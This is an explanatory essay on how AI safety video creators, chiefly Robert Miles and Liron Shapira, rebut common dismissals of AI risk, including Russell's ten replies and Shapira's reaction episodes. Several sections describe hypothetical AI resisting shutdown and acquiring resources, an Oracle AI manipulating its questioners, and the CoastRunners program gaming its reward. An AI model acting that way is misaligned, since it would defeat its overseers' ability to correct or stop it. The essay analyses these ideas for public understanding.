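# How AI safety video creators answer common dismissals of AI risk, and whom their answers reach

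## The dismissals, the creators and the formats

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI drives humanity extinct or leaves people permanently without control over their future. People disagree enormously about how seriously to take it, even those who sell the technology. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense. People who share Huang's view often give a short reason for it, called a dismissal here, such as that these machines are decades away or that someone can always switch them off. Safety creators, who make videos or podcasts arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that this deserves action, have spent years answering dismissals. Robert Miles and Liron Shapira are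 the best known for doing so.

### The case that safety creators defend

Companies are working to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and may well succeed. Nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend. This is called the alignment problem, and Kaste (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that some researchers think the methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder. A system with superhuman ability and the wrong goal would have reason to stop people from correcting it, and might be able to. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reduce the worry to two steps: an AI with superhuman capacities could use them for any kind of goal, and some of those goals might require destroying humanity.

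People who worry about AI risk disagree about how strongly to state the conclusion. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a podcast interview, Miles said that he thinks a bad outcome is the default, but that the case for concern doesn't depend on this. It is enough, he argued, that the impact will be very large and that nobody has a convincing technical account of why current methods would produce safe systems. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went much further on the same podcast, saying that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like modern methods, would be "a death sentence". Miles's case doesn't rely on that stronger claim, so a critic who refutes it would still have to answer Miles.

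Five terms come up constantly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Miles explains the "general" by contrast with AlphaGo, a program that beats any human at Go but can do nothing else, so losing to it has no consequences beyond the game. An AGI could both draft contracts and debug software. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, as if AlphaGo's lead over human players extended to physics and persuasion.

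The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A gifted chemist may work on vaccines or on poisons, and a superintelligence could in principle care only about collecting stamps. (Miles named his online community's chatbot Stampy, after a stamp-collecting machine from one of his old videos.) Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an AI the same subgoals. The stamp collector gets no stamps once someone switches it off, and it gets more if it has money. An AI with the goal of curing malaria would also try to stay on and gain resources, even if nobody had programmed it to fear death.

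P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses that run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). LeCun and Hinton both pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, and Yudkowsky is the writer who did most to start the field of AI safety, so expertise alone does not determine the estimate. People also don't always mean the same thing by their estimates, since many name no date. Shapira specifies a period, giving about 50% over roughly twenty years. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), he added that the figure isn't precise and that anything from 10% to 90% would do.

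### Four families of dismissal

Most dismissals fall into four groups, according to which part of the basic case they deny. The best figures on how common they are among specialists come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academic researchers. Field drew the survey's statements from 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, so the wording is close to what such researchers say.

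| Family | A typical statement | Experts who agreed, in Field's survey |
|---|---|---|
| It will not happen, or is far off | "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% |
| It will not have harmful goals | "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% |
| People will keep control | "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |
| The people who worry are ignorant, self-interested or bad for business | "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 17% |

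The figure for the last family is probably too low, because Field asked only about safety work getting in the way and left out attacks on the people who do it. The 42% also needs caution, because Field set a high bar for AGI, defining it for his respondents as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. He also warns that AI moves so fast that surveys a few years old are unreliable, and his respondents answered before February 2025.

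Experts who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that people could turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool and contrasts it with a view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. If he is right, a video that refutes the claim that people could turn AIs off leaves the related beliefs in place, and the viewer may rely on one of those instead.

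Some dismissals attack the people worried about AI risk and, unlike the others, don't dispute any step in their argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of these insults from print, including "technophobic", "paranoid" and "fearmongers". A speaker's motives can be a fair reason to trust him less, particularly if he sells the technology he warns about, but they don't settle whether the danger is real. Both camps question motives. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the far pessimistic end of the P(doom) range, attributes much scepticism to the salaries, stock options and reputations that AI researchers stand to lose.

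His catalogue of about 35 objections, in six groups, also includes some that fit none of the four families. Someone who says "let the smarter beings win" makes no prediction, and may accept the whole basic case and not mind the outcome. People who complain that other problems matter more usually also believe that AGI is far off, but they need not. The self-described sceptic internetofbugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, bases this complaint on harms that AI already causes, such as disinformation and faulty facial recognition.

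Sceptics are therefore a mixed group, and they disagree with one another as much as with people who worry about AI risk. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides them into boosters, who think AGI may be only a few years off and see little danger in it, and realists, who doubt that it is close and worry about present harms. A creator who persuades a realist that AGI is near removes one dismissal but may turn the realist into a booster.

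### Dismissals and worked-out arguments

A dismissal gives a reason for rejecting AI risk but, unlike a worked-out sceptical argument, doesn't identify which step of the basic case fails, offer evidence, or deal with the obvious reply. One example is "Just turn it off", which Miles answers neatly by comparing AlphaGo with a general system. AlphaGo cannot do anything about its off switch because the switch is outside its world. A general system can reason about being switched off and plan around it, just as AlphaGo does with moves in Go.

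Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a fuller argument of the same kind. He has put the chance that things go well by default at about 90%, partly because he thinks AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in fatal ones, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. Miles's comparison with Go doesn't address this argument. The disagreement is over whether the early failures will be visible and whether developers will fix their causes or just patch the symptoms.

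Writers on the worried side do not always distinguish the two. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) separate people who deny any danger from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent, and they describe the sceptics as better informed. But they then classify all the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", and put Shah's under "Crux of Time Illusion". They reply that his expectation is "not necessarily true" and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. That may be good advice, but it gives no reason to lower the 90%.

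Safety creators sometimes do the same. Shapira's *Sitemap* (2024) lists an episode on Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued against AI hype at length and in detail, under a title saying that he "Can't See AGI Coming". The blurb to Shapira's *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* (2025) invites listeners to judge whether the other side is offering "sophisticated cope". Titles and blurbs are written to attract clicks, so they are weak evidence of what happens in the episodes, but they do affect how a sceptic expects to be received.

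Some evidence supports the idea that sceptics haven't met the arguments. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of those who were very familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But this may be partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn its safety vocabulary, and the well-informed group, about a quarter of the sample, included safety researchers. Ignorance also cannot explain the views of the sceptics who know the material best. In the long interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher in the field, re-examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the case for AI risk and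 asks how much of it holds if AI improves smoothly, with no single system leaping ahead.

### The two creators and their formats

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and began a PhD in AI but left. He became known as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and then opened his own channel. So many Computerphile viewers followed him that he had a thousand subscribers before he had a thousand views, he recalls in Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. He also narrates the animated channel Rational Animations. He writes and edits everything closely, and interviews make him nervous because he can't do that there. YouTube appeals to him partly because of a theory that people credit books for arguments they really got from summaries or videos, which therefore have more influence than people admit.

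Shapira is a software entrepreneur with a computer science degree from Berkeley who has read Yudkowsky since 2007. He started Doom Debates, a YouTube show and podcast, in mid-2024, after years of arguing on Twitter and what he calls "hate-listening" to podcasts whose hosts nodded along while guests waved AI risk away. His viewers pay for nearly all of it through donations, according to Shapira, in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*

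The two men's temperaments partly explain their formats. Miles's best-known reply to dismissals, a 2020 video that answers ten of them, is a list rebuttal, meaning a scripted video that answers several dismissals in turn without a critic taking part. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, by the computer scientist Bengio (2024), is a written counterpart. A list rebuttal lets the creator be very precise, but it also lets him choose how to word the views he refutes.

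In a reaction episode, the host plays a critic's talk or video and pauses it to reply. The host decides where to pause, and the critic is not there to correct a misreading. Shapira regards such episodes as a way to hit back, and he publishes them even if the critic has declined to come on the show. His targets have included the investor Ben Horowitz and the physicist Roger Penrose.

In a live debate, the critic is there to reply. Shapira has debated the economist Robin Hanson and the chemist Lee Cronin live. At a Berkeley conference in June 2026, he defended his claims against a circle of challengers, a format he copied from the YouTube channel Jubilee (Shapira, 2026).

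An appearance on someone else's channel can use any of these formats, but it reaches a different audience. Shapira has been a guest of the television host Dr. Phil and on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, whose followers did not come to hear about AI risk. A creator whose own channel covers another subject can reach a similar audience by raising AI risk there. At a training programme for AI safety video makers, a book reviewer named Lauren told Shapira that she had been "drip-feeding" the topic to viewers who never look for it and are hostile to anything about AI.

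### Three tests, and the trouble with volunteers

A format works on the sceptics it is supposed to answer if they see it, engage with it and change their minds. View counts don't identify who watched, so they can't show whether sceptics did. Engaging means doing more than clicking, such as watching to the end, writing a reply or accepting an invitation to debate. Showing that people changed their minds requires knowing what they thought before and after watching, and preferably what similar people who never watched thought.

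The last test is hard to pass, and it differs somewhat from Shapira's own goal. He says guests on his show never change their minds, with one exception. He wants to make it awkward for prominent people to repeat their views unchallenged, and a show could do that without changing any guest's mind. But the last test is the one that matters for judging whether replies to dismissals persuade anybody.

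Self-selection interferes with all three. It is the distortion that arises when the people measured chose to watch, attend or answer. For example, suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 people worry about AI. A video about AI risk draws 100 of them and 20 of the others, and it changes nobody's mind. Its audience is 83% worried, compared with 20% of the town. If 50 of the worried viewers and 2 of the others then answer the creator's survey, 96% of respondents will take AI risk seriously.

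Asking people before and after they watch helps only partly. If 5 of the 20 unworried viewers change their minds, the video has persuaded a quarter of the sceptics who watched it. But those 20 were curious enough to click, so their response is a poor guide to how the 780 who didn't click would respond.

Real surveys have this problem too. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly one in ten answered. He acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and he reports academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately to limit the effect. Of his 111 respondents, 24 dropped out before the final third of the questionnaire. An experimenter can remove the choice of what to watch by randomly assigning who watches a video, but the participants will still be people who agreed to take part.

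## Robert Miles's 2020 video: ten dismissals and the replies

In his ironically titled video *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety* (2020), Robert Miles argues against ten dismissals of AI risk in turn. The list comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, a blog post that put the same ten to ChatGPT, also credits him. Russell published his own replies in 2019, at length in *Human Compatible* and more briefly in an essay adapted from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. The replies below are Russell's. Miles wrote his own script, so the verdicts apply to the arguments and not to how Miles puts them.

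Most of Russell's replies depend on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Sceptics can challenge several of the ten replies by doubting that future systems will work this way, and the best objections do this.

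### "We will never make AGI"

A sceptic in 2019 could make a respectable case for this. The founders of the field thought in 1956 that a group of scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer. A British government report concluded in 1973 that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised, and the expert systems of the 1980s disappointed their buyers. Russell tells this history himself. A report from AI100, a long-term study of AI at Stanford, said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible.

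His reply is that experts have been wrong about such things before. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a weak argument, because confident predictions of success have failed just as badly, such as the one for the summer of 1956. Russell makes a better argument in brackets when he says nobody has any evidence that no physically possible arrangement of atoms could outperform the human brain. That is enough to answer people who say "never", though it doesn't show that anyone will find such an arrangement.

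Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, makes a subtler version of this argument. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. The reply works because one species can lose control of its future to another that is worse than it at some things.

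Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy offer a worse answer in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). They write that most people who doubt that superintelligence is coming still give it a very small chance, and that even the tiniest probability counts heavily when multiplied by infinity. Russell's case doesn't need this reasoning, which would justify dropping everything for any danger somebody can imagine.

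By late 2026, the claim that we will never build AGI has become very hard to defend. AI models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People can still argue about how far there is to go, including whether this already amounts to AGI and what is missing.

### "It's too soon to worry", and overpopulation on Mars

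The sensible version of "too soon" is that working on the problem now wastes effort, because people who live closer to it will know more about it and have better tools. Somebody in the 1500s who foresaw the industrial revolution, for example, could have done very little to steer it.

Russell replies that when to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as how far off the problem is. Nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. If a disaster is 30 years away and the defence takes 25 years to build, work must start within five years, and if nobody knows how long the defence will take, there is no safe date to wait for. He adds that the worry never depended on AGI being close, and that Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* sceptics often have in mind, declined to predict a date.

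Russell's asteroid analogy is good, but it makes his side's case look stronger than it is. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path, and engineers understand roughly what it takes to move one. In 2019 nobody knew what an AGI would consist of, so early research might have addressed the wrong kind of machine. The analogy shows that a threat being far off doesn't by itself justify doing nothing, but Russell needed a further argument to show that work in 2019 would have helped.

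Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, made the comparison to overpopulation on Mars, and later used Alpha Centauri instead. His version suggests not only that it is too soon to worry, but also that nobody is trying to reach the place where the problem would arise. Russell points out that people are spending huge sums on more capable AI. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In the book, he also takes Ng literally. He argues that Mars can support nobody, so a single astronaut would overpopulate it, and that this is why the groups that hope to send people there are developing life-support systems.

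Both dismissals are weak in late 2026. Many experts in Field's survey still thought AGI was too far away to worry about, but AI systems have changed greatly since they answered. The doubt about wasted effort has also weakened, because researchers can now run a capable general system and study what it does instead of guessing what one might look like.

A related habit is to point to an old scare that came to nothing. Miles told Shapira in 2025 that the millennium bug "was nothing because there was big drama", meaning that alarmed programmers repaired the critical systems in time. Similarly, he says that people who thought the risk of nuclear war was unacceptably high during the cold war were right, even though the war never came. These are fair examples, but the reasoning has to be checked in each case, because a baseless scare also ends with nothing happening.

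### "AGI won't have bad goals unless humans put them in"

People want to survive and get their way at least partly because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, but no such process produced computers. Yann LeCun says AIs have no reason to feel jealousy or have a self-preservation instinct unless people build these in, and that he can't see why anyone would. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

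Russell agrees that nobody needs to build in such instincts. He argues that they will emerge anyway as subgoals of whatever objective people do build in, because "it's hard to fetch the coffee if you're dead". This idea is called instrumental convergence. To people who hope that a clever enough machine would work out better goals for itself, Russell replies that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, objects that a program able to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell answers, correctly, that it may well understand this and still have no reason to care, since those problems are not part of its objective, just as a burglar can know that the householder minds and steal anyway.

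A sceptic does better to accept all this and ask how likely it is. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers will actually produce. Human writing gives a language model its abilities and also a good deal of information about what people want. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel doubts the "brain in a box" picture, in which one powerful system arrives without weaker predecessors. If progress is smooth instead, developers should see weak versions of a bad subgoal first. A coffee robot that fought off anyone trying to unplug it, for example, would never go on sale. This counter-reply is strong against faults that show up early, but weak against those that appear only once a system is capable enough to hide them.

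In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, made the broader charge that the case for doom lacks evidence. The charge is fair against what Russell wrote in 2019. The coffee robot is a thought experiment, and his main real example of a machine with a badly chosen objective is the software that selects what people see on social media. Its objective is clicks, and he argues that it gets more of them by changing users' tastes until they are easier to predict. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences in the book, but in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation.

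Experiments give firmer evidence than the coffee robot does. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points. Instead of finishing the course, the program circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more. The researchers had not intended this. A defender of the dismissal can correctly say that people still put the goal in, by rewarding points when they wanted a race. But this is also an example of Russell's point that people fail to specify objectives completely, so it is not reassuring that the goals come from people.

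Misbehaviour of this kind is much weaker evidence about extinction. A boat circling for points is harmless, and the experiment can't show whether a far more capable system would have lasting aims of its own or could defeat a determined human effort to stop it.

Miles would put the burden of proof on the other side. He told Shapira that anyone building a bridge needs a coherent technical argument for why it won't fail catastrophically. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is, which is what Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu want evidence for.

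### "We should have no explicit goals for AGI at all"

One dismissal holds that if the wrong goals are dangerous, we can build AI without goals. Russell replies that a machine without objectives has no intelligence, because it has no basis for choosing one action over another and may as well be a random number generator. His reply answers the literal proposal but does little to answer a better version, which is to build a tool that answers questions and does nothing between them. Many of the experts in Field's survey expected AIs to remain tools of this kind.

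Russell takes tools seriously elsewhere in the same chapter, where he discusses an "Oracle AI" that can only answer questions. He thinks it could still cause trouble. If its objective is to give accurate answers quickly, it has an incentive to acquire more computing power, and even to control its questioners so that they ask only simple questions. But when participants at a 2018 Berkeley workshop considered what they would do if they knew superintelligence was less than a decade away, Russell said he would persuade developers to build an Oracle and hold off on AI that chooses its own actions in the world. He argued that developers might agree because an Oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, and that it would almost certainly be easier to control. He and the sceptic therefore agree on the main point, but differ over how much work it takes to make a tool safe.

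Russell's own design for safe AI goes some way towards the proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he suggests machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they don't know at the start and have to learn from what people do. Nobody writes down an explicit goal such as "fetch the coffee". A sceptic could fairly say that Russell has adopted a refined version of the crude dismissal he refuted.

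Since 2020, developers have given language models tasks, software to operate and permission to carry on alone, because customers will pay more for a finished job than for advice. In late 2026 agents of this kind are ordinary products. In 2020 a sceptic could still have pointed to a language model that only predicts text, with no explicit aim in the world, as an example of what future AI would be like. Developers could still build AI without explicit goals, but the dismissal works only if nearly all of them do.

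### "There will be teams of humans and AIs cooperating"

David Kenny, then a vice president at IBM, assured the US Congress that AI systems are meant to augment human intelligence, not replace workers. The argument for not worrying about safety is that every human-AI team will include a person who notices when the machine goes wrong.

Russell likes such teams but observes that a team fails if its members have different objectives, so proposing one highlights the alignment problem without solving it. He is right, but he doesn't address the strongest part of the dismissal, which is that human teams are full of people with clashing motives and still work tolerably well because colleagues check one another.

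People can check an AI's work only while they can keep up with it. Suppose an AI makes 400 changes a day to a company's software and its human colleague has time to read 40. Nine in ten changes go in unread, however good the colleague is. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and AI agents also work together in large teams, so the person is often closer to a manager than a teammate. This dismissal has aged badly because it described how people hoped to use AI.

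Elon Musk has proposed a more extreme version of the idea, in which people merge with the machines through implants. Russell thinks the technical obstacles may be surmountable, but he says that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake.

### "We cannot control research into AGI"

This is the only dismissal on the list that someone very worried about AI might also believe. The knowledge is public, the rewards are enormous, and a country that stops has no guarantee that its rivals will stop too.

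Russell first complains that people hear a call for a ban whenever anyone mentions a risk. He points out that an engineer who worries about containment in a nuclear plant is not trying to stop nuclear physics. The complaint fairly described his own position in 2019, but it's less useful now that many safety creators, including Shapira, do want a halt.

Miles's historical example is genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists worried about splicing genes from one organism into another, and two meetings at Asilomar in California led to a moratorium and then to safety guidelines. The US guidelines later included a ban on funding approval for work that alters the human germline, the part of the genome that children inherit. More than fifty countries later outlawed such work. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of human embryos, two or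 more of which had led to live births, there was an international outcry. Scientists have mostly stayed away from this technology despite its huge potential, and the research hasn't just moved to countries without rules.

Russell acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Editing embryos takes special equipment and human subjects, and governments already watch that branch of medicine closely. None of that holds for AI, and he admitted that nobody had yet proposed a plausible form of regulation to curtail it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he adds that enforcement looks hard, given how badly the world has done at containing malicious software. His reply therefore refutes the general claim that research cannot be curtailed, but leaves open whether AI is an exception.

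In 2019 Russell could not show what a rule on building AGI might look like, but governments have since introduced measures that do. Training the largest models takes many specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Neither measure stops anyone from building AGI, and training methods that need less computation would weaken both.

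The claim that nobody can slow AI research down is an odd reason to ignore safety. If the claim is true, working out how to make AI safe becomes more urgent.

### "You are just against AI because you don't understand it"

Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared people who worry about AI with weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Based on four interviews, *Popular Science* reported that genuine AI researchers were not worried. According to Russell, all four had in fact told the magazine that keeping AI safe in the long run mattered.

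Miles gives two replies to the charge that people who raise concerns about AI are Luddites. He lists some of those people, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, none of whom could be called ignorant of computing. He also says the charge is like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they point out that somebody needs to control the fission reaction. In his 2020 Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, the blogger Scott Alexander valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now took the subject seriously enough to write books about it.

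Russell's list of eminent people refutes the claim that only ignorant people worry about AI. It doesn't show that the worry is correct, because eminent people have been wrong about many things, as Russell's own story about Rutherford shows. A stronger version of the dismissal is that people who build real systems learn how brittle those systems are, and so develop a sense of what is likely that philosophers lack. The list is no answer to this, because Turing and Wiener never trained a modern neural network. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did, and their later warnings are a better answer than Russell could give in 2019.

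Safety creators can be accused of the same thing when they assume that sceptics haven't done the reading. The Alignment Newsletter summarises conversations with four researchers, including the newsletter's own author, who expected people to solve AI safety "by default". All four worked close enough to the subject to know the traditional arguments, but found them relatively unconvincing. Like Garfinkel, they also thought sudden jumps in capability were relatively unlikely. In late 2026, there are leading experts on both sides, so neither can settle the argument by calling the other ignorant.

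### "If there is a problem we will just turn it off"

The most intuitive of the ten dismissals is that people could switch an AI off. AI runs on electricity in buildings that people own, can't guard the substation, and needs people to repair the cooling. Turing raised the possibility of switching it off, though without much faith in it. The engineer Bryan Cantrill similarly argues that intelligence alone isn't enough to build things in the physical world.

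Russell says that switching off a superintelligent machine won't work because it will already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. This is instrumental convergence again, since the machine can't achieve its objective if it is off. In the book he adds that some software already has no convenient off switch. Programs on a blockchain run on many computers at once, and stopping such a program might mean destroying a large part of the internet or the financial system.

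The reply about the off switch holds if the machine is superintelligent and has a fixed objective. Garfinkel's point about smooth progress challenges the first condition, because people will have years of practice with switches that work. Russell himself challenges the second in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he reports a proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) that a machine unsure of what people want has no incentive to resist being switched off, and usually has a reason to leave the switch alone.

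For example, suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

- If it goes ahead without asking, the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0.
- If it proposes the plan and lets the owner use the switch, she allows a good plan and stops a bad one. That is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

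The robot serves its owner best by leaving her in charge. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan and E stands for the average, waiting for her decision yields E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the E[U] from acting alone or the 0 from shutting down.

This depends on the owner knowing what is good for her. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and once e passes 40% the robot does better to ignore her. A robot that becomes certain of its plan also gains nothing by waiting. Still, the result means Russell's reply can't apply to every possible intelligent machine. Resistance to the off switch comes from a particular way of building machines, and a different design might avoid it. "Just turn it off" still fails as a dismissal, because somebody has to do the safety research that would make it true.

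In late 2026 the operator of a data centre can still cut the power, so the claim that we can just switch an AI off is true of any single installation. It fails for models whose makers have published the weights (the numbers that define a trained model), because anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and no one person can switch off every copy. A hospital or bank that has handed its work to an AI will also hesitate to turn it off on suspicion alone.

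### "Talking about the risks of AGI is bad for business"

On its face, this dismissal is a reason to stay silent about the risk, not a reason to believe that AI is safe. Russell quotes a more serious version from the AI100 report: if the public meets AI with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps could slow it down or drive it underground, and impede the work that makes it safe.

He replies that disasters harm an industry far more than warnings do. Several countries gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl, and he says that since 1990 new nuclear plants have entered service worldwide at about a tenth of the earlier rate. He also says that if nobody knew about the risks, nobody would pay for research to reduce them. Pinker argues that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with the dangers anyway, so there is no need to raise alarms. Russell compares this to telling people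 not to call an ambulance after a hit-and-run because someone will call one.

The ambulance is a complete answer to Pinker, but the nuclear example can support either side. A supporter of nuclear power would say that fear shrank the industry far more than the accidents justified, and that people burned coal instead and died of the smoke. On that view, talk of risk did great damage. Russell recalls that in 2016 advisers to David Cameron, then British prime minister, feared that AI would go the way of genetically modified crops in Europe, which they thought had been regulated too early and too strictly. He grants that their concern had some validity. His reply shows that silence is a bad policy, but not that every kind of alarm is harmless.

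The dismissal has failed as a prediction about business, because Dario Amodei's warnings have not kept customers or investors away from Anthropic. Some critics now make the opposite complaint, that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

### Miles's return to this kind of video

In 2025 Miles told Shapira that he had become more political, "but small p political". The technical questions still interested him most, but he thought that what people decided to do now mattered more. He had recently felt motivated to work on videos of the type "I keep seeing people saying this and it's wrong for the following reason", and he named the ten-reasons video as an earlier example. His latest video then gave advice on careers in AI safety. He was trying to hire people because production had "always been way too slow", and he expected to have a new video out "pretty soon".

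He also said he didn't want to pick out the people with the worst arguments and make fun of them. That is a real risk when rebutting a list, because most of the ten dismissals are one-line remarks, several from interviews and public letters, and the people who made them had no chance to improve their wording. Miles asked Shapira who on the other side had taught him something new. Shapira named the economist Robin Hanson, as well as Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two critics who have read the case for doom closely and reject it. Miles said he should probably engage with them more.

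## Doom Debates episodes that answer a critic's recording

Miles didn't want to single people out, but Shapira does in his reaction episodes. He released at least seventeen of them between July and December 2024, going by the list in mypodcastdata's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*. One answers a newspaper column and the rest answer talks, interviews and videos. Most have the critic's name in the title, and some titles give Shapira's verdict, such as "Bret Weinstein Bungles It On AI Extinction".

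### Play, pause, reply

When Shapira pauses a recording, he often says what he takes the speaker to mean before he replies. A typical exchange opens the 2024 episode on Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Casado talks for just under a minute about eighty years of steady progress in AI, in which every supposed breakthrough turned out to be one more step. Shapira replies for nearly three minutes. He grants that it is fair to ask why this moment should be different, then answers that ten years earlier he could easily have listed things AI couldn't do, such as hold a conversation in English, but now he struggles to make such a list.

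Viewers hear the claim from the person who believes it, unlike in a rebuttal to a list of common dismissals. Playing the recording also makes it harder for the host to skip the awkward parts. In 2016, the entrepreneur Maciej Ceglowski gave a talk against the idea of superintelligence. Shapira's episode on it has separate chapters for Ceglowski's arguments from life experience, brain surgery, childhood and Robinson Crusoe. A writer choosing ten common dismissals would probably leave all four out. The format also let Shapira answer a talk that was eight years old.

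Shapira is aware that the critic can't object, which is the main drawback of answering a recording. He says of Casado that "he can correct me if I'm wrong", and several times he guesses what Casado would reply and then answers the guess. His worst response is to Casado's claim that language models do "kernel smoothing", a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging the data points near it. Shapira plays the phrase three times. He says Casado really means "stochastic parrot", a well-known put-down for language models, and compares him to a racist who picks a coded word to avoid a slur. If Casado had been there, he could have answered that he meant the statistical method. Shapira also makes a good technical objection, that a network with many layers does something very different from averaging.

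The choice of recording matters as much as the choice of clips, because people speak less carefully than they write. In August 2024 Shapira answered Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who had just co-written an essay arguing that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Shapira used a podcast interview about the essay, which was probably easier to rebut than the essay itself.

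Sceptics use the method too. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport describes going "beat by beat" through an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky to find sloppy thinking. He complains that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone would succeed in building a superintelligence. That may be true of the interview, but interviewees answer the questions they are asked, and Yudkowsky has written about that question at length elsewhere.

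### Bryan Cantrill's case

Bryan Cantrill co-founded Oxide, which designs and sells server racks. In his conference talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, Cantrill (2023) says that stories in which AI kills everyone depend on the AI engineering a weapon. Nuclear weapons are heavily guarded, so the weapon in these stories is a new bioweapon or molecular nanotechnology (tiny machines built molecule by molecule). He thinks bioweapons are much harder to make than people suppose. He once read a whole book about nanotechnology before realising that nobody had built any of the things it described. His other objections include that a computer program has no arms or legs, and that people would unite to fight it and might enjoy doing so. But he sets these aside to ask whether intelligence is what makes somebody an engineer.

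His evidence is a series of bugs, any of which could have ended Oxide. In one, the processor on a new board would not start. It waited 1.25 seconds, then began its power sequence again. The engineers improved a power supply that was already very good, and the chip maker's test tool found nothing wrong with it. They spent weeks on nearly blind experiments, such as attaching fine wires to pins that should have made no difference. Eventually they found that the voltage regulator was setting the correct voltage but never sending the message to confirm it.

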